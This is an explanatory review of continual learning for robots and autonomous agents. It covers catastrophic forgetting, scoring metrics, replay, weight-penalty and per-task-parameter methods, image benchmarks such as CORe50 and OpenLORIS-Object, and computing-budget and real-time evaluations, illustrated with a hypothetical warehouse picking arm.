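# Lifelong learning for autonomous agents and robots: what continual learning requires beyond fixed datasets

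## How a robot's stream of data differs from a fixed dataset

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that keep learning from new data without losing what they learned before. Ordinary machine learning avoids this problem because engineers collect a dataset, shuffle it, run a model through it many times and then stop. The shuffling matters because the usual training methods treat each small batch of examples as a fair random sample of everything the model has to learn. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) defines continual learning as the case where these conditions don't hold, because the data or the goal changes over time or the learner never has all the data at once.

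A robot that works for months will meet objects, rooms and faults that were not in its training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning for machines with bodies, gives this as the reason to keep training after deployment. A robot's data also arrive as a stream that is unshuffled and never complete.

### Terms, and the standard test

A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the arm remotely, and training adjusts the policy until it copies their actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts for itself, and training uses rewards, numbers that rate the results. Data collected with the current version of the policy are called on-policy. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction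 into actions. Developers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) explains, then train it further on robot demonstrations.

Training a network on something new changes the same weights that carry its old abilities. If those abilities collapse as a result, this is called catastrophic forgetting. A network's ability to learn new things is called plasticity, and long training can reduce it (loss of plasticity). Preserving old abilities conflicts with learning new ones, since keeping the weights fixed would prevent both forgetting and learning.

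Researchers usually test for all this by dividing a dataset into tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, into twenty tasks of five categories each. The network trained on one task at a time, saw each example once, and was tested on all twenty tasks after finishing each one. Similarly, in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a policy learns a sequence of tasks, typically ten, from 50 demonstrations each and loses access to earlier tasks as it moves to new ones.

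Results are usually compared with two reference runs. Sequential fine-tuning trains one model on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, while joint training uses the data from all tasks together. Methods that reduce forgetting, such as replay (mixing stored old examples into new training data), aim to close the performance gap between the two.

The test makes learning easier in four ways. Someone has already divided the data into tasks, and the examples within each task are still independent random draws. Each example comes with the right answer, and nothing the learner does affects what it will see next.

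### One shift at a picking station

Amazon runs a fleet of warehouse arms that lift packages off a conveyor belt with suction cups and set them on small mobile robots. (A fleet is several robots that share a policy or pool their data.) *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handles up to 5 million packages a day. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses laboratory robots with four cameras, each taking 30 images a second at 480 by 640 pixels. A hypothetical warehouse arm with the same cameras would produce 4 × 30 × 28,800 = 3,456,000 images in an eight-hour shift, or about 3.2 terabytes before compression. If the arm made 1,000 picks an hour, that would be 432 images per pick.

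A dataset of 3.5 million images is large by machine learning standards, but most of these images add very little, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene and push the network's weights in almost the same direction. In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on video in order reduces accuracy. They trained a video network from scratch on short clips of people handling objects, then tested how well its features could be used to recognise the action. Accuracy was 54.9 percent with shuffled clips and 46.1 percent when the clips were in order and each batch ran along the videos one by one. It fell to 30.3 percent when each batch took one clip from each of many videos and the next batch took the following clip from the same videos, which made successive batches nearly identical. The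 two ordered runs used the same clips. The drop in accuracy depends on the footage. With a second collection, of general human activities, the three figures were 46.3, 44.7 and 43.5 percent.

Han and colleagues' run on a single unbroken video is closer to the arm's situation, and the result was much worse. A pretrained image network's accuracy on test photographs fell from 74.4 percent to 1.8 percent after one ordered pass through a video of a walk around Venice lasting 1 hour 50 minutes. When they removed from each update the part that pointed the same way as recent updates, the network kept an accuracy of 51.8 percent. So correlation between successive updates caused most of the drop, and a correction that takes little computation prevented much of it. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023), learning from one stream matched shuffled training at a batch size of one, given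 suitable pretraining, a well-chosen pace of weight updates and no momentum (a common technique that carries earlier updates forward).

A robot's stream also doesn't mark where one task ends and the next begins. On a sorting belt, boxes may dominate in the morning and plastic bags after lunch, and a new seller's cardboard tubes may start to appear among the bags at three o'clock, all without any signal. Lesort and colleagues distinguish streams in which labels announce every change, some changes, or none, and warn that a learner that misses a change will forget. The usual benchmarks belong to the first group and the belt to the last. Fixed datasets can also leak information about later tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier studies of vision-language-action (VLA) models scaled the robot's actions with statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, computed before training began. A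 robot on the belt can't do this, because in the morning it has no data on the tubes that will arrive in the afternoon.

The arm's own actions also determine what data it collects. Amazon's older rule of thumb placed the suction cups as near the centre of each visible package as possible, so the log contained little data on picks near the edges. Li and colleagues therefore built a second training set in which about 41,000 of some 395,000 picks could land anywhere on the package, though they still tended towards the centre. A wrong answer on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, but when a clumsy grasp topples a pile, the robot faces an arrangement that no demonstrator ever showed, and its errors can compound.

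The robot gets little feedback on all this data, with only 8,000 outcomes for 3.5 million images. Even that is more than most robots get, since a perception system in Amazon's cells detects without human help whether a package arrived. It does not detect why one fell, and the cameras cannot see factors such as weight distribution inside the package. Robots with less structured jobs need more help. Lesort and colleagues list object labels, a definition of success and notice of which task is under way, all of which take up a person's time. Failures, which probably teach the most, are also scarce. In test cells modelled on the warehouse ones, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) recorded missed picks at 2.23 percent with the existing method and 1.80 percent with an improved one, over a million picks each. At those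 rates, the invented shift would have between 144 and 178 misses. The 2023 team had to oversample failures until they made up about 15 percent of the training data. *Physical AI* sensibly concludes that the difficulty moves from gathering more data to finding the few experiences worth learning from, such as a grasp that keeps slipping.

Amazon's belt stands still while the arm works on a scene, which makes the task considerably easier. *Learning to Live* (2026), a proposal for robots that learn over long periods in human environments, stresses that the physical world changes during tasks as well as between them. Packages also keep arriving during training, and the arm has to keep working. If an update takes an hour, the arm makes another 1,000 picks with the old policy before the new one is ready.

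Storage and energy set further limits. Three hundred shifts of raw images would take up nearly a petabyte. Compression reduces that greatly (Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations fit into 35 gigabytes), but somebody still has to decide what to keep. Lesort and colleagues' formal definition requires that the memory hold far fewer examples than the learner has seen and that each step of learning stay within a fixed limit on computation. Power is less of a constraint for an arm plugged into the mains than for a mobile robot, which has to move, see and learn on one battery.

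A robot's mistakes can also have physical consequences, whereas an image classifier's mistakes during training waste only electricity. When an Amazon robot arm misses a package, the package may stay on the belt or fall back onto it, and the arm tries again. If the package lands off the belt, it can block the work cell until a person comes, and Amazon may have to count it as lost or damaged. People can also take control of a robot that is about to fail. This is called an intervention, and the correction can serve as training data. In a laboratory, someone also has to return the scene to its starting state, which is called a reset, before the robot can try again. Lesort and colleagues add that a robot cannot return to an earlier point in its life to repair a bad round of learning, so one failed update can spoil those that follow.

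Last, the robot's body changes. After eight months of use, though perhaps not after eight hours, a suction cup may be worn enough to leak, and the same command on the same box then gives a different result. Arm models and gripping tools also differ from cell to cell across Amazon's fleet, partly because the hardware changed during the years of deployment. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining on more recent data improved their predictor of pick success. This is consistent with conditions changing over time, but the recent dataset was also larger (395,000 picks against 230,000), so recency alone may not explain the gain.

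The arm may not need continual learning at all, because its owner can send the data from every shift to a data centre, shuffle it into everything older and train again from scratch. Lesort and colleagues concede that, where this is possible, the problem becomes ordinary machine learning again. Amazon's 2023 system did something similar, with a shallow model that takes little compute to retrain. For VLAs, Zhu and colleagues call repeated retraining on all accumulated data computationally prohibitive, which is plausible for daily updates but less obvious for yearly ones. Shuffling breaks up the runs of similar frames and makes the order of tasks irrelevant, but the arm still influences its own data, and the sparse feedback, broken parcels and worn cups remain.

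### How to score a learner that keeps learning

The standard measures all come from the score matrix, a table whose entry c(i, j) is the score on task i after the learner finishes training on task j. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who introduced the matrix in this form, put the indices in the opposite order.) In the example here, which uses invented numbers, the arm learns boxes, then bags, then tubes, and the score is the percentage of successful picks.

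| | Boxes | Bags | Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning boxes | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| After learning bags | 70 | 80 | 25 |
| After learning tubes | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Separate policy, trained on that task alone | 90 | 75 | 88 |

The average score is the mean of the row for the end of training: (60 + 65 + 85) / 3 = 70.

Backward transfer is the change in an old task's score after later tasks. For K tasks,

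backward transfer = the mean of c(i, K) − c(i, i) over tasks 1 to K − 1.

The score for boxes fell from 90% to 60% and the score for bags from 80% to 65%, so the average change is (−30 − 15) / 2 = −22.5 percentage points. A negative result means forgetting, while a positive one means that later learning improved the older skills, which does happen.

Forward transfer is how much earlier learning helps or hinders a new task, but researchers define it inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues compare the score just after training on a task with that of a policy trained on the task alone. Bags gained 5 points from coming after boxes and tubes lost 3, so averaging the two gives a forward transfer of +1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare the score just before training on the task with that of an untrained network, which gives (30 + 25) / 2 = +27.5 for the same table.

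Liu and colleagues define forward transfer differently, as the average success rate on a new task during training on it. This measures speed of learning but includes no baseline, so an easy task scores well whatever came before it. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) uses a learner starting from scratch as the baseline. It subtracts that learner's average performance during training from the average after earlier tasks, then divides by the baseline's remaining room for improvement. If a robot averages 70 percent while training on bags after boxes, and 60 percent while training on bags from scratch, the result is (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. Forward transfer figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

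A smaller problem with backward transfer is that several robot papers report "negative backward transfer", which reverses the sign, so a positive number means loss and lower is better. This measure also usually averages the loss over every later stage of training instead of using only the final result. In the table, boxes lost 20 points after bags and 30 after tubes, for a mean of 25, and bags lost 15 points. *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for robot policies, averages over all tasks but the last, which gives 20. Liu and colleagues' printed formula divides by all three tasks, which gives 13.3 if the last task counts as zero.

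Averaging over stages is useful because it captures temporary drops in performance. Suppose the score on boxes had dropped to 20 after the bags and then recovered to 60. Ordinary backward transfer would still be −22.5, while the stage-by-stage version would rise from 20 to 32.5. *ACCRUE* reports both kinds of measure and notes that the one taken at the end ignores temporary drops. Only final performance matters for a policy that goes into service after all training is over, but an arm that works between updates would have handled boxes poorly until the score recovered.

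Neither version is very informative without the scores. A policy that never got above 10 percent on boxes and then fell to zero has lost only 10 points, so it appears to forget less than the one that fell from 90 to 60. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found this problem in practice. With very little replay, every policy forgot almost everything, and the size of the measured loss mostly reflected how good each policy had been to begin with.

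The matrix also leaves out most of what went wrong on the shift, including damaged parcels and the minutes people spent on rescues. Lesort and colleagues recommend reporting memory, stored samples and computation alongside the scores, and they single out sudden drops in performance as a serious concern for robots in safety-critical work.

### Where the question came from

Robotics researchers called for lifelong learning early, and for a different reason from the one that dominates now. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, criticized robot learning for dealing with isolated tasks, each learned from scratch on slow hardware. A robot that faces many tasks in one body and one environment could carry knowledge across them. Thrun's mobile robot, Xavier, first learned to predict the effects of its own actions, then used those predictions while learning to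 drive to a marked target. It needed fewer than 19 attempts with the predictions and 24 without them. When the target moved between attempts, it needed 25 with them and 35 without. The training data for the predictions came from some 700 attempts. Saving five to ten attempts per task, the robot would need roughly 70 to 140 tasks to save that many, although Thrun notes that nearly all of the data were a by-product of other experiments.

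In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued more generally that robots need such transfer to learn control in complex settings in moderate time. They tested two approaches on another mobile robot, a HERO-2000, in indoor navigation and a simple find-and-fetch task. Forgetting played little part in this work. Xavier kept all its training data for driving and replayed them after each attempt, which was feasible with a few dozen short attempts but is not with 3.5 million images a shift.

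By 2019, forgetting had become the central problem in continual learning, and most of the research no longer involved robots. Lesort and colleagues objected that most recent work ran only in simulation or on static datasets, which gave no insight into whether the methods would help a robot. They explained that robots break, are slow and expensive to repair, and need someone on hand to recharge them and put them back in position.

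In *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Parisi and Kanan (2019) argue that preventing forgetting on simplified classification tasks is too narrow a goal and would not produce an autonomous agent. They wanted robots to have a curriculum that orders tasks from easy to hard, transfer between tasks, and curiosity, an internal reward for progress that leads the robot to choose its own practice. It is a short position paper with no experiments, and they acknowledge that a good set of developmental stages is hard to select. A curriculum and curiosity are also difficult at the picking station, where the belt sets the order of tasks and the robot would lose parcels by experimenting. Parisi and Kanan's description of real-world data as non-stationary and correlated in time has held up well.

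So has the complaint about testing. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues could still write that developers evaluate VLAs mostly on fixed datasets.

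## Image datasets fed to a learner in sequence

Most methods for preventing forgetting come from experiments in which a network learns to label photographs, a few categories at a time. Some retrain the network on old examples, some make important weights hard to change, and some give each task its own weights. Most of the scores below date from 2017 to 2023, and a current network would beat many of them. The comparisons between methods are more useful than the scores, especially where researchers removed a simplifying condition from the test and the ranking changed.

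### Replay

Replay draws its old examples from a store called the buffer. In the version that Hayes and Kanan describe in *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices* (2022), the buffer has a fixed size and holds roughly equal numbers of examples from every category seen so far. A buffer of 1,000 images would hold about 100 from each category after ten categories and 50 from each after twenty. Once the buffer is full, each new example replaces a random one from whichever category has the most. For each update, the program draws a few stored examples at random, adds the new example and adjusts the weights once on the mixture.

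Mixing works because each update has to suit both new and stored data. If a change to the weights would help with cardboard tubes but ruin recognition of boxes, the stored images of boxes in the batch produce a large error that pushes the weights the other way. The ratio of new to stored images varies between methods. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, combined every 128 new images with 128 from a buffer of 40,000.

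*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) found, on four image benchmarks, that a network can train repeatedly on a very small buffer of images from old tasks without doing worse on other images from those tasks. The paper attributes this to the data from later tasks, which keep the network from fitting the stored images too closely. Plain replay also beat the more elaborate methods of the time and required little more computation than sequential fine-tuning.

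Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), instead uses the buffer to check updates. If an update would raise the error on the stored examples, GEM alters it by solving a small optimisation problem, which is slow. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania's *GDumb* (2020) reports that GEM took 5,238 seconds on a benchmark where training without protection against forgetting took 105.

### Penalties on changing important weights

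Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, stores no examples at all. This is attractive where privacy rules forbid keeping images of somebody's home. After the network has learned task A, EWC records the value of every weight and estimates how much each one matters to A. While the network learns task B, training minimises this quantity, in the notation of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020):

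L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ_i F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

- θ stands for all the weights together and θ_i for one of them.
- L_B(θ) is the ordinary error on the new task. With this term alone, the method would be sequential fine-tuning.
- θ*_A,i is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A, so the squared bracket grows as the weight moves away from that value.
- F_i is the importance of weight i for task A.
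- λ is a number that the researcher picks to set how much the old task counts against the new one.

The sum runs over every weight in the network. Suppose λ is 2 and two weights each move by 0.5. A weight with an importance of 8 adds 1 × 8 × 0.25 = 2, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.025. Training therefore leaves the first weight almost where it was and uses the second to learn the new task. The 2016 paper compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with F_i setting the stiffness.

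The importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. To estimate it, the program takes examples from task A and calculates how steeply the log of the predicted probability changes with each weight. It then squares that slope and averages over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* used 200 examples to estimate it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found the estimate stable.

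EWC's formula is based on probability theory. The data of task A imply a probability distribution over possible weights. This distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights and narrow in the directions where F_i is large. The approximation uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it ignores interactions between weights. It is also likely to get worse as the weights move further from their old values.

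EWC has to record the weights when a task ends, so a person or the system must identify when that happens. According to Prabhu, Torr and Dokania's figures, EWC also uses memory equal to about four times the size of the network during training, which is a lot for a VLA with billions of weights. Distillation, a related approach, penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, using an older copy of the network as the reference.

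### Separate parameters for each task

*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) adds a new network, or column, for each new task and freezes the old ones. Connections feed the old columns' features into the new column, which may or may not use them. Nothing flows in the other direction, so later learning cannot cause forgetting, but it cannot improve old skills either.

The number of connections grows quickly because each new column connects to all earlier ones. Ten tasks need 45 sets of connections, and 100 tasks need 4,950. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (November 2026) uses fewer numbers for each connection. In the original design, a connection in one layer is a d × d matrix. The paper replaces it with the product of two thin matrices that contain 2 × r × d numbers in total, where r is much smaller than d. With d at 512 and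 r at 8, for example, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. While learning a task, the network also learns a gate that turns off connections to columns that don't help. The number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks.

*PackNet* (2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the weights that contribute least, freezes the rest and uses the freed weights for the next task. A mask for each task records which weights to switch on. The method works well until the network runs out of free weights, as it eventually does. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania reproduce a comparison on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, in which PackNet reached 55.96 percent accuracy, the best of nine methods that stored no examples. EWC reached 45.13 percent.

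However, a mask or a column only helps if the program has a label for the current task, which that comparison supplied at test time. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that EWC, trained on handwritten digits two at a time, scored 98.64 percent with a label showing which pair each digit belonged to and 19.8 percent without one. A network that recognised only the last two of the ten digits would score about 20 percent, so without task labels EWC prevented almost no forgetting. A belt carrying a mix of boxes, bags and tubes provides no such label. A robot that follows verbal instructions does get something like one, so the lower score may be too pessimistic for it.

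### Datasets closer to a robot's view

Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, complained that the evidence for these methods came from very short sequences of large tasks, often just two, or from artificial ones such as digits with scrambled pixels. Their dataset has 50 household objects in ten categories, including cups, scissors and remote controls. A person held each object at arm's length and turned it slowly in front of a camera for 15 seconds. They repeated this in eleven sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, with different backgrounds and lighting. This produced 164,866 images. Three sessions served as the test, and the learner received the other eight in one of three ways:

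- **New instances.** Each of eight batches is one session with all 50 objects.
- **New classes.** The first batch has ten objects and each of the next eight has five more. No object ever comes back.
- **New instances and classes.** The data arrive in 79 small batches, which bring new objects as well as new views of old ones.

Sequential fine-tuning, if the researchers tuned it carefully, was almost as accurate as training on all the data so far when every session included all the objects, but it completely forgot old objects when they never came back. Lomonaco and Maltoni's own method froze the lower layers and kept two sets of weights for the last one. It trained a temporary set on each batch, then copied the weights for that batch's objects into a permanent set. This kept the network from forgetting everything old, but in the 79-batch version it was still only about half as accurate as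 training on all the data.

How much a learner forgets depends heavily on whether old things return, and in most places where robots work, they do. A kitchen robot sees the same cups every day, so the new-classes test probably exaggerates how much it would forget about them. The test may be about right for objects that appear only once a year, such as Christmas decorations.

The better of two networks identified only 69 percent of the test images correctly, even when trained on all the data at once. Lomonaco and Maltoni therefore advise readers to ignore a method's absolute accuracy and look at the gap between it and the accuracy from training on all the data at once, since a better network raises both.

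In CORe50, a person still chose what the camera saw. For *OpenLORIS-Object*, She, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead mounted depth cameras on mobile robots and filmed 121 objects of 40 kinds in homes, offices and shopping malls. They varied the lighting, the clutter, how much of the object was hidden (none, a quarter or half) and how large it appeared in the image, each at three levels of difficulty. While one factor changed, the others stayed at their easiest level. A learner might train on brightly lit objects, then normally lit ones, then dim ones, over nine tasks.

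The team ran nine algorithms, including EWC, distillation and generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old images. Of the four factors, lighting caused the most trouble. Across methods and factors, accuracy was only about 40 to 50 percent on conditions that the learner had not yet trained on. When all four factors came one after another in twelve tasks, average accuracy on earlier tasks fell below 60 percent, from as much as 80 percent with a single factor. She and colleagues call this measure "backward transfer", but it is an accuracy and not a change in score. Retraining on all the data so far did best. None of the nine methods kept a small buffer of real images, so the team did not test ordinary replay.

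OpenLORIS-Object and CORe50 soon became the basis of competitions. *IROS 2019 Lifelong Robotic Vision Challenge* (She, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports over 150 teams for the competition on OpenLORIS-Object. The CVPR 2020 competition used CORe50, and its finalists had to submit programs that the organisers ran on shared hardware (*CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition*, 2020).

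### Training from scratch on the buffer alone

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania thought that many benchmarks made continual learning too easy, and they built a deliberately crude method, GDumb, to show it. GDumb stores examples in a buffer as data arrive, keeping the categories balanced. When someone requests a prediction, it trains a network from scratch using only the examples in the buffer.

GDumb's network carries nothing over from one stage to the next, so the method is hardly continual learning. That makes it a good baseline, because its score measures how well a network can do with the buffer alone. If another method scores lower with the same buffer, its training on the rest of the stream hasn't helped.

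Many methods scored lower than GDumb. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 61.3 percent. The best rival, a form of replay that selects the stored examples an update would damage most, scored 49.3 percent. Plain replay scored about 41 percent, GEM 17.5 percent, and generative replay 15.3 percent with roughly eleven times the memory. GDumb also took only 60 seconds, compared with 250 for EWC, even though it ran on a slower graphics card.

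GDumb didn't win every comparison. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, with 2,000 stored images, it averaged 45.2 percent, while BiC, which corrects the last layer's bias towards recent categories, averaged 63.8 percent. In another version of the test, where the network began with 50 categories and gained one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4 percent and BiC 47.1 percent. Both versions used the same photographs, so dividing them into tasks differently was enough to reverse the order. GDumb also lost to replay with a tiny buffer when the test revealed the task, scoring 60.3 percent to replay's 68.5 percent.

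Some of the comparisons somewhat favored GDumb. It could go over its buffer many times and used strong data augmentation (artificial variations of the training images), while many competing methods had a single pass through the data. To stay current, GDumb would also have to retrain whenever its buffer changed, which takes a minute with thumbnail images and would take far longer with a large robot policy.

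In *RanDumb*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that the features networks learned online were worse than fixed random ones. Despite long sequences of updates, the networks had apparently learned very little about how to represent an image.

### A fixed computing budget

Benchmarks usually limit how many old examples a learner may keep but not its computing time. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argue that benchmarks should limit computing time instead. Storing one large benchmark in the cloud cost at most six cents a month by their estimate, while a single training run on it cost about 100 dollars.

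In one study, every method could keep all past data, but the computation for training was fixed at each step. One stream added 1.2 million images in twenty steps to the 1.2 million in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Another consisted of 580,000 photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them. The fixed computation was enough to train on roughly a quarter to a half of the stored data per step. Methods that needed more computation per update got fewer updates. Distillation, which also has to run the old network, got two thirds as many as plain replay, and methods that used a lot of computation to choose stored examples got half as many.

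No method consistently beat plain replay that drew equally from all categories. On the ImageNet streams the differences were small. Plain replay averaged 55.9 percent against 54.9 for one of the best distillation methods when new images arrived in random order, and 64.9 against 64 when they arrived category by category. On the landmarks the gap was wider, at 35.7 percent against 26.4. Choosing stored examples by clustering did worse than choosing them at random. Training only on the newest data made the network forget the original ImageNet categories completely.

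The landmark results also suggest that much of distillation's disadvantage came from the computation each update required. Distillation finished 11.41 points behind plain replay when plain replay had 40 updates per step, but only 3.85 points behind when it had 400. Distillation might catch up given enough computing. The study covered additions to replay but not EWC, and it left out most methods with separate parameters because they require the task's identity.

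The assumption that storage is nearly free suits photo websites better than robots. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues quote a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, storing the raw images from one shift of the picking arm described earlier would cost about 64 dollars a month, and storing 300 shifts would cost around 19,000 dollars a month before compression.

### A stream that does not wait

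A fixed budget still lets the learner finish each step before the next one begins. Ghunaim and colleagues also removed that allowance. They used CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs in chronological order, and the learner had to predict where each was taken. New batches kept arriving while the learner trained. If training on one batch took longer than the gap between batches, the learner missed the batches that arrived in the meantime, and its old version kept making the predictions.

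If a batch arrives every 15 seconds and a learner needs 60 seconds to train on it, the learner misses batches 2, 3 and 4 while training on batch 1, then trains on batch 5, then on batch 9. In an eight-hour shift, it trains on 480 of the 1,920 batches that arrive, a quarter of the data.

Its predictions are also out of date. The update from batch 1 is ready for batch 5 and is used through batch 8, so the newest data behind any prediction are four to seven batches old. Suppose cardboard tubes first appear in batch 102. The learner is still training on batch 101, so it starts on tubes at batch 105 and has an updated model ready for batch 109. For seven batches, or 105 seconds, it handles tubes without having trained on one. A learner that kept up would do this for only one batch. If tubes appeared only in batches 102 to 104, the slow learner would never train on them unless it saved the batches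 it skipped.

Ghunaim and colleagues set the stream to the fastest speed at which plain replay could keep up, and measured accuracy on each batch before training on it.

| Method | Cost relative to plain replay | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE (replay with a modified error measure) | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF (distillation) | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk (penalty on changing weights) | 2 | 16.07 |
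| PoLRS (trains three copies to adjust the learning rate) | 3 | 13.59 |
| MIR (selects which stored examples to replay) | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| GSS (selects a diverse buffer) | 6 | 9.10 |

The methods rank almost in order of how much computation they need, with the least demanding first. Faster hardware could help the slower methods keep up with the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues tested this by slowing the stream until each method could keep up, and they gave plain replay the same amount of computation to spend on extra updates. RWalk then beat ordinary replay, but it and every other method in the comparison lost to replay with the extra updates, which led GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5.

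### Labels that give the answer away

The accuracy in that table is a flawed measure because people tend to upload several photographs from the same place in a row, which makes the last few labels a good guide to the next one. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and repeats the most common recent label. It was right 50 percent of the time on the landmark photographs, which have 10,788 categories. On CLOC it scored 17 percent, higher than four of the seven methods in the table.

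Trained networks can exploit the same shortcut. Hammoud and colleagues built a method called OverAdapt, which freezes all but the last layer of a pretrained network and trains that layer only on the newest images. By the usual measure, it scored 82 percent on the landmarks, more than 30 points above the best previous method, and 27 percent on CLOC. On test images from the whole stream, it scored 5 percent on the landmarks and 1 percent on CLOC because it had forgotten almost everything.

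Hammoud and colleagues propose testing on images slightly further ahead, at the shortest distance where the blind classifier does no better than chance. That was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. Methods that trained only on recent images lost about 70 points on the landmarks. Methods that drew evenly from all past data scored about the same as before, which put them well ahead. The researchers conclude that remembering old data helps a learner adapt to new data, contrary to the common view that the two conflict. This is plausible for landmarks, since old pictures of the Eiffel Tower help with new ones. It may hold less well where the right answer changes, as when a worn suction cup makes an old grasp fail.

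The finding also affects the real-time results. A slow learner in Ghunaim and colleagues' test works from older labels, so some of its loss may come from missing the shortcut rather than from failing to adapt. The main conclusion still seems to hold, because simple methods also did best when Hammoud and colleagues ran their corrected measure with one update per batch. The best method on the landmarks scored 29 percent by looking up the most similar stored images, with no network training.

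On a real belt, a box usually follows a box, and a robot should use that pattern. But the resulting score doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise boxes. Repeating the previous label also depends on learning the right answer immediately after each prediction. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies streams where the answers come late, which is closer to what most robots face.

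### Learning on small devices

Hayes and Kanan studied learners that must run on a phone, a headset or a household robot. They required each method to learn from one example at a time, in any order, in a single pass and without knowing the task. To save computation, they froze a pretrained network and trained only the classifier on top of it. They tested seven such classifiers on five small networks with 0.9 million to 11 million weights.

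Two of the classifiers are trained very differently from a neural network. Nearest class mean keeps a running average of the features for each category and assigns a new image to the category with the closest average. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) does the same but also tracks how the features vary together. The order of the data doesn't affect nearest class mean, because an average is the same whatever order the values are added in.

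The table gives the average accuracy over the five networks, in percent. Places-365 is a collection of 1.8 million photographs of scenes.

| Method | OpenLORIS-Object, one video at a time | Places-365, shuffled | Places-365, one category at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 89.8 | 44.0 | 2.9 |
| Nearest class mean | 80.8 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Replay, 2 images per category | 93.7 | 43.4 | 20.7 |
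| Replay, 20 images per category | 95.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 |
| SLDA | 97.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

Unprotected fine-tuning almost completely failed when the categories of Places-365 came one at a time, but it reached 89.8 percent on the robot videos, where categories recurred. This matches the result from CORe50. Fine-tuning did much worse when it got only one video of each kind of object, and the averaging methods and replay performed better in that case.

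For this harder test, Hayes and Kanan also calculated a combined score:

score = 20 × log(a² / (p^0.25 × c^0.25))

Here a is the accuracy, p the number of stored parameters and c the running time in seconds. Nearest class mean came first with 43.8, ahead of replay with 20 images per category (43.2) and SLDA (40.4). The order of the top two matters little, because a slightly different weighting could reverse it. If the logarithm is to base ten, doubling the accuracy adds 12 points, halving the memory adds only 1.5, and a lead of 0.6 corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 3.5 percent. The formula also omits energy use, which matters for battery-powered devices.

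Frozen features work better when the pretraining fits the task. In Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, training only the last layer scored 23.73 points below training the whole network. With stronger pretraining, the gap shrank to 9.45 points. Better pretrained models therefore make low-compute methods more attractive, but a frozen network cannot learn to detect anything its features leave out.

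### What a learner that never acts can teach

Benchmarks like these have several advantages. They are cheap. The 1,500 hours of computing behind the budget study would cost about 4,500 dollars at the rental price given in the study. They are also repeatable, so Lomonaco and Maltoni could average their results over ten different orders of the same data, whereas a robot at work cannot repeat the same shift. They can isolate one cause, as OpenLORIS-Object does with lighting, while in a real building the light, the clutter and the people all change at once. And because the data are public, other researchers can find mistakes, as Hammoud and colleagues did with CLOC.

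Three findings recur across these experiments and are probably worth carrying over to robots. Plain replay is hard to beat when every method gets the same computing time. Forgetting is much milder when old categories return. A ranking of methods means little without the test conditions, because the division into tasks, the time limit and the choice of measure each changed which method ranked first.

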